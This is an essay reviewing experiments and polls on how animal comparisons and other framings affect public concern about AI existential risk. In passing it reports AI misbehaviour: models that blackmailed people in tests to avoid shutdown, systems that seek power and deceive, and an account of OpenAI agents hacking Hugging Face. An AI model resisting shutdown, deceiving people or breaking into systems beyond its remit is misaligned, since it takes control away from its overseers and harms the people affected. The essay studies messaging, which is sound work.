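The poll also tested the second species argument without the image of a particular animal. The version AI Impacts published is four sentences about "other animal species" and doesn't mention gorillas or chimpanzees. The only animals it names are elephants and beetles, which appear in an objection. So the poll doesn't show whether a reader who imagined a particular gorilla would have reacted more strongly.

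One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising p(doom), about as expected of a control, but third from the top for being compelling. In the comments under a copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on the forum LessWrong, one reader sensibly suggested that it was compelling as an argument about music. A campaigner who asks an audience whether a comparison with gorillas is compelling could get high ratings for the same reason, without having made anyone more worried about AI.

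The probabilities were also erratic. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but then cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero. People who used a slider changed their answers much more, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. People who used buttons also gave lower initial answers. Young's explanation is that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

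The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. Readers noticed that it gave the experts' estimate of the risk as around 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%. Participants who deferred to the experts would therefore usually lower their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes control might also reassure somebody whose own guess was 24%. A comparison with a tiger cub can't reassure people in this way because it doesn't include a number.

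### When readers also see the objections

In some of the smaller polls, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. This is a *backfire*, in which a message lowers the belief it was meant to raise. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their p(doom), a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so this result is less likely to be luck than the small rise in the main poll. But nobody randomly assigned people to see the counterarguments or not. Those who saw them took part in separate polls, which may have differed in other ways.

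The reversal may be quite reasonable, though Grace and Young found it confusing at first and one of their readers called it embarrassing for humans. Someone who has picked up a high p(doom) from films and headlines may never have heard a good objection. If they then read a short argument whose conclusion they already half accept, followed by three new objections, they could reasonably become less worried. The reader who called the result embarrassing suggested adding a reply to each objection to see whether the effect disappeared.

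A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a similar format. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Soares could reply to each objection, and the audience asked questions at the end.

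Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from ranges and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

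The people who knew least about the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine went up and none went down. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but two people are too few to show much.

So objections don't always make a message backfire, at least when a speaker is there to answer them. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and its median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should sound more worried after the talk. Soares, the speaker, was also an author of the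 study. The survey doesn't show which part of the hour changed people's minds, or whether any of his comparisons helped.

### What longer reading changed

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a much larger experiment on his readers in 2016. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is risky, including one of his own and Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution*. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and two-thirds of the readers had no idea who had written their essay.

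Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. All four essays on AI did better than the placebo, but the differences among them were not significant, so Urban's essay showed no clear advantage. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of his staircase with ants near the bottom, because the essays differed in length, style and content. Participants may not even have read about the staircase, which comes in the second part of Urban's essay, since Alexander listed the essay under the title of the first part.

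About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, which is impressive for a single essay. But one commenter counted 3,627 people in the original survey and only 2,347 in the follow-up. Those who came back may have been the ones who found the subject interesting. Another commenter suspected that people had been polite to a writer they liked, and wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result. Alexander had partly guarded against this by not asking half the participants for their views beforehand, so they had no earlier answer to raise. But they could still tell what he hoped to hear. Nearly all of them had also come across the debate before.

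In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 of their 815 paid participants read a packet they called "Doomsday." It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of models that blackmailed people in tests. The packet compared AI with nuclear weapons but not with any animal.

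Hou and colleagues report their results as *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the reading packet had an effect as if it had none. For the question of whether AI is good or bad for society, the Bayes factor was about 147,000, so the packet almost certainly made participants more pessimistic about AI, at least for the moment. Participants also had less faith in safety testing afterwards, with a Bayes factor of about 37. That result is less secure because the questions on testing were different before and after, which may explain some of the change.

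The result on losing control of AI matters more for the comparison with gorillas, and it was inconclusive. After reading about AI systems that seek power, deceive people and resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, these readers thought worse of AI but didn't clearly become more likely to believe that humans would lose control of it. The experiment had only 97 participants and asked different questions each time, so it could have missed a real change. Still, someone who leaves a campaigner's talk disliking AI may not have accepted the argument about control.

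The other 718 participants took part in the main experiment, which came closer than any other in this group of studies to changing only the wording. Hou and colleagues gave them neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems as if they had minds, for example by saying that they "think". The other described how the systems work and the companies that use them. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, they found evidence of little or no difference between the versions on every question but one, where the result was inconclusive.

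Melanie Mitchell and others worry that describing AI as a mind misleads people. This experiment suggests that doing so in a single article has little immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a gradual effect from years of such language. It is also only a rough guide to the effect of animal comparisons, because replacing "the mechanisms behind them" with "how they think" leaves the article's message much the same, whereas telling someone that humans will be the ants adds a new claim.

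### Which doubts an animal could answer

Alexander also asked his participants to rate the likelihood of separate steps in the argument. Before reading anything, they gave an average of 6.8 out of 10 to a hostile superintelligence defeating humans, and 7.3 to human-level AI becoming superintelligent within 30 years. They were more doubtful that anyone would build human-level AI before 2100 (5.7), or that it would become superintelligent within a year (4.8). Comparisons with ants and chimpanzees mostly illustrate how badly people would do against something much more intelligent, which these participants already found one of the easier steps to accept.

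Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses comments that other Americans wrote in 2023 about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% of the sample disagreed. Their most common reason, given in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more. In 23.4% of comments, people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 21.6% they said AI wasn't a threat yet; one person wrote that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message.

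Animal comparisons don't address most of the objections in the comments. Asking why the chimpanzees never switched us off answers the claim that AI will always be under human control, but only 8.8% of the comments made that claim. Stephen Hawking's anthill answers the claim that a machine without feelings has no reason to harm anyone. Comments of that kind were grouped with claims that AI isn't intelligent or independent enough to be dangerous, and the whole group made up 5% of the total. The anthill may be an excellent reply to people who think machines need feelings to do harm, but it doesn't give the larger groups a reason to worry about AI before climate change, or to start worrying now.

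Many people objected to the comparison in the sentence. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities warns that comparisons with other threats may provoke a backlash, but notes that someone can reject the comparison and still be quite worried about AI. An animal comparison might cause the same trouble, since a listener who dislikes being compared to an ant may argue about that instead of about AI.

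Messages about existential risk also did poorly when campaigners tested what would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first and children also did very well, while existential risk came last overall and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

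Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so this ranking of 18 messages is much more reliable than the one from AI Impacts. But the method measures only relative appeal. A participant who found every message persuasive would still have had to call some the least compelling, so a theme can come last without putting anyone off. Trippenbach and colleagues also compared themes and tactics, not animals, and three messages are a small sample of what a person could say about extinction.

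Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme fails partly because people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that this explanation applies to AI. Animal comparisons could be seen as an attempt to supply that connection, since nearly everyone has encountered dogs and ants. But people remember those encounters from the human's perspective. To follow the comparison, they have to imagine being the animal, which may be no easier to connect to their own lives than a takeover is.

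### After the Hugging Face incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. In a *dial test*, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

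For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

This result is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes. The participants also supported the six policies in the script, such as requiring companies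 to have a "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

A message about AI risk can work without describing a real event. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Every story raised concern, but the versions about one person raised it more than the versions with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling version was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, the only personal story that hadn't come from the news. This doesn't show that invented stories are better, because nerve agents are frightening whoever designs them. The results do suggest that focusing on one person helps make an example vivid, and the anthill comparison doesn't do that.

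The Hugging Face incident shows harm without malice better than the anthill comparison does, because it involves real AI. Hawking had no such example in 2015. The usual objection to the anthill, that ants didn't make the builders, doesn't apply to the incident, since people did make these agents. Speakers can also use the incident to answer some of those who say that AI isn't a threat yet, which they can't do with an animal comparison.

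The incident can't show what would happen if AI were as far above us in intelligence as we are above gorillas. A comparison with animals can help an audience picture that situation, but the claim that we will end up there needs as much support as before the incident.

The anthill might still help correct a wrong impression. When Engagious told people about Hugging Face, they brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which lorries attack people. The script may have encouraged this by mentioning Hollywood. A true story about AI agents that hacked a company could strengthen the idea that the danger is an evil machine, which Hawking was trying to correct when he brought up the ants. Mentioning the ants might weaken that idea, but it might also make a real event sound like another parable.

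A researcher could find out by giving some people the account of the incident with that sentence and others the account without it. The test would have to be large, because a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × *σ*² ÷ *δ*² people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's changes in p(doom) and *δ* is the difference the researcher wants to detect. If *σ* is 15 percentage points and the sentence about ants adds 1.3 points, as much as a whole argument did in the AI Impacts poll, each group would need about 2,100 people. The total would be more than seven times the number of people Grace and Young polled.

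## How people respond to animal metaphors and to being compared with animals

Psychologists have tested whether people judge the same facts differently when only the metaphor in a text changes, most famously in texts about crime. A difference in judgement caused by how the facts are described is called a *framing effect*. The experiments don't mention AI, so applying their results to the ants or gorillas in AI warnings is an inference.

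### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the others that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or tougher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most of the other students proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

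These answers resemble what people would do about a real beast or virus. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 other people how to deal with each one, the respondents wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop the virus from spreading.

In a second experiment, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" produced a similar difference. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor had no such effect. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" readers and 22% of the "virus" readers chose to look further into the police or prisons, but there was no clear difference when it came in the last sentence.

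Only 15 of the 485 students identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the statistics. In the 2013 follow-up experiments, described in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it. If the same is true of AI warnings, asking people which comparison persuaded them would not reliably show which one did.

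### Whether the effect is real

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four similar experiments for *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a version without a metaphor, which simply called crime "a problem". They also tried removing phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before they read about crime, reading made them favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments had only about 250 people each, so a small effect could have gone undetected, but the fourth had 1,026.

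Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement came from how everyone had classified neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies participants could choose. In 2011 people had rated these programmes as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 a new sample rated them as closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the programmes and combined the data from Steen's fourth experiment with data from a new experiment of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of "virus" readers.

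The new ratings were a fair reason to reclassify the programmes. But under the old classification, the same data showed the opposite effect, with the virus metaphor making people favour enforcement. The effect isn't very secure, because reclassifying just one of the five programmes reverses it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then avoided the problem by asking 521 people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Among those who read the "beast" version, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the "virus" version. The researchers count this result as significant because 54.4% of all choices fitted the metaphor, when chance would give 50%. A direct comparison of the two groups is less convincing, since a gap that wide would occur about 8% of the time even if the metaphor had no effect. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment was nearly three times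 as large, whereas Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that a metaphor could make more difference than party.

A smaller study, Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), found the effect in 115 people's answers, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. With those answers included, as in the original study, the difference was not significant.

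These experiments suggest that an animal metaphor changes a few people's answers at most. If the effect is real and also applies to AI, the choice of animal could influence which policies people want, as well as how worried they are. A tiger cub might make them think of cages and skilled keepers, and so of ways to contain AI, while a rival species might make them ask why anyone would create it. These are inferences from a different situation. The crime report used its metaphor in passing, whereas someone who compares people to ants usually wants the audience to think about the comparison, which gives them a chance to argue with it.

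### Animals like humans, or humans like animals

Most animal comparisons in AI warnings put people in the animal's place. The direction of the comparison may matter. In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) conclude that saying animals are like humans widens people's moral concern, while saying humans are like animals does not.

In one study, 36 Australian students wrote about how humans and animals are similar. About half mainly described animals as like humans, and the others mainly described humans as like animals. The students then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. Those who had described animals as like humans marked about 20 on average, and the others about 14. The wording may not have caused this difference, because students who already cared about animals may have been more likely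 to describe them as human-like.

The second study dealt with that problem by giving each of 52 students one of two editorials. One said that animals avoid pain and seek pleasure "just like humans", and the other reversed the comparison. Readers of the first marked 15 animals on average, and readers of the second about 10. But Bastian and colleagues left out two readers of the second editorial who each marked more than 23 animals. Including them would shrink the gap from about five animals to under four, and a gap that small could more easily be due to chance. Neither study had a neutral group, so the results could also mean that comparing humans to animals narrows people's concern.

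Bastian and colleagues explain the difference with a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977. In "chickens are like people", chickens are the *subject* and people are the *referent*, the thing the speaker compares them to. Tversky argued that we judge similarity by matching the subject's features to the referent's, and that features only the subject has lower the perceived similarity more than features only the referent has. We know much more about people than about chickens, so people have many more features to match.

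An invented example shows how this works. Suppose people and chickens share 6 features, people have 8 that chickens lack, and chickens have 2 that people lack. We subtract the subject's unmatched features in full, but only a quarter of the referent's:

- "Chickens are like people" scores 6 − 2 − (8 ÷ 4) = 2.
- "People are like chickens" scores 6 − 8 − (2 ÷ 4) = −2.5.

The facts about people and chickens are the same in both lines, but the second comparison seems much worse.

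Someone who says "you would be the chicken", as Geoffrey Hinton in effect has, makes people the subject of the comparison. If Tversky's theory applies, listeners will think of how they differ from a chicken, such as in having speech, laws and the ability to plan, and may decide the comparison is silly. The speaker could instead draw attention to something people and chickens share by starting with the chicken and saying, "A chicken feels pain and fear, as you do, and has no say in what happens to it." In the second study, readers of the editorial that compared animals to humans rated a cow's or sheep's capacity for sensation higher, but not its intellect.

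This advice about wording is an inference, and several of its steps are weak. The students were deciding whether to care about animals, not whether to fear for themselves, so the reworded sentence might only make people feel sorry for chickens. Tversky's theory is about how alike two things seem overall, whereas the AI comparison is about the relation between a much cleverer being and a less clever one. Listeners can think they are nothing like a chicken and still see that something much cleverer could decide how they live.

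The chicken comparison may also work less well on people who eat chicken. Bastian and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see fewer human-like qualities in animals they use for food. If so, some listeners may not think a chicken's life is bad enough to worry about sharing it. A comparison with dogs would avoid this problem, but it may not worry people either, because most think dogs live rather well.

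### What Americans compare AI with

Campaigners who compare people to animals also compete with the pictures of AI their listeners already have. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected these pictures by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They gathered nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

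| Comparison | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10% |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10% |
| Search engine | 1,029 | 9% |
| Child | 419 | 4% |
| Animal | 210 | 2% |
| God | 141 | 1% |

Even in the small group of animal metaphors, the AI was the animal, which reverses the comparison in the warnings. One person compared AI to a dog learning tricks for rewards, and another to a tame wolf that could be dangerous. A listener who already thinks of AI as an animal may be confused to hear that people will be like dogs to a superintelligent AI.

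The survey can't show how many Americans think of themselves as the ants or chickens, because respondents filled in a blank about what AI is like, and "we would be its ants" doesn't fit. They were also asked how AI works, which invites answers about present systems. Still, people who think of AI as a calculator or a search engine, tools with no goals of their own, would have to change their view of AI considerably before they worried about being its chickens. This suggests that campaigners should explain why an AI might pursue goals at all before they compare people with animals.

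Thinking of AI as far above us doesn't necessarily make people afraid of it. Cheng and colleagues found that comparing AI to a god was one of the strongest predictors of trusting it and being willing to use it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that describing the gap in ability may not be enough to alarm an audience, since people can imagine a superior being as kind.

The way AI is presented can change how much of a mind people think it has. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone then rated the extent to which the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion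 video gave higher ratings than the other groups. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, had the same result.

The mind-like wording that Hou and colleagues tested had little effect. The companion video had a larger effect, perhaps because it presented a full argument for a way of seeing the models. But none of the videos presented AI as an animal.

If comparing AI to a tiger cub affects people the way comparing it to a companion does, it could make them more willing to believe that AI has intentions, a belief that most warnings about losing control depend on. It might also make them think that AI has feelings such as anger or hunger, which would undermine the anthill comparison. Both effects are guesses based on an experiment that used a much friendlier image.

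### How the comparison can go wrong

Listeners can take an animal comparison literally. AI Impacts illustrated the second species argument by asking whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. In an online discussion of how to explain AI risk, one writer found this needlessly abstract and suggested asking whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. Another preferred the original because it leads directly to the thought that people may be inventing something more powerful than themselves. A third predicted that many people would reply that "orangutans cannot invent humans". A fourth agreed with that reply, because orangutans never invented humans and companies train AI very differently from how humans evolved.

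This is an anecdote about what a few people interested in AI risk expect others to think, but it shows that people who know the argument well can disagree about whether the same sentence is clear.

The comparison can also offend people. Calling someone an animal is usually an insult, and propagandists have often compared people they despised to apes, rats or insects. A listener whose ancestors were the target of such propaganda has good reason to dislike being compared to a gorilla, even by someone who means no harm. The speaker can make clear that the comparison applies to everyone, including the speaker and the people who build AI. This seems likely to help, but the studies of crime and moral concern didn't test it.

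Another common answer is that we are kind to our pets. Listeners who say this have understood the comparison and picked a different animal, as Steve Wozniak did. Repeating how much cleverer the AI would be doesn't help, because they have already accepted that. The speaker has to explain why an AI would treat us more like ants than dogs, or why living like a well-fed dog would still be a loss.

Another forum user described trying to explain the risk from AI to his or her father, who at first thought the danger was people with bad values getting hold of powerful tools. The user explained that an AI's own goals could be the problem, and gave the example of highway builders and an anthill. The user reports that this helped, but the evidence is again only an anecdote, and the father heard the explanation and the example together, so either could have made the difference. The user concluded that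 an analogy works best when it supports a precise idea rather than replacing it.

A comparison can also persuade people so well that they give up. Readers of the crime report could imagine Addison hunting its beast, but ants can't do anything about a dam. Someone who fully accepts the comparison with ants may conclude that there is no point in trying to stop AI. I. J. Good's comparison with lemmings carries a similar risk, because lemmings in his comparison can't help running off the cliff. This danger is plausible, but it is not a finding from these experiments.

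Joe Carlsmith's chimpanzees and the orangutans in the AI Impacts question avoid this fatalism because the animals still have a choice. But giving them a choice makes the example impossible, so listeners may take it literally. A speaker can avoid this problem by using the ants only to explain indifference, then saying directly that people, unlike ants, can still decide what to build.
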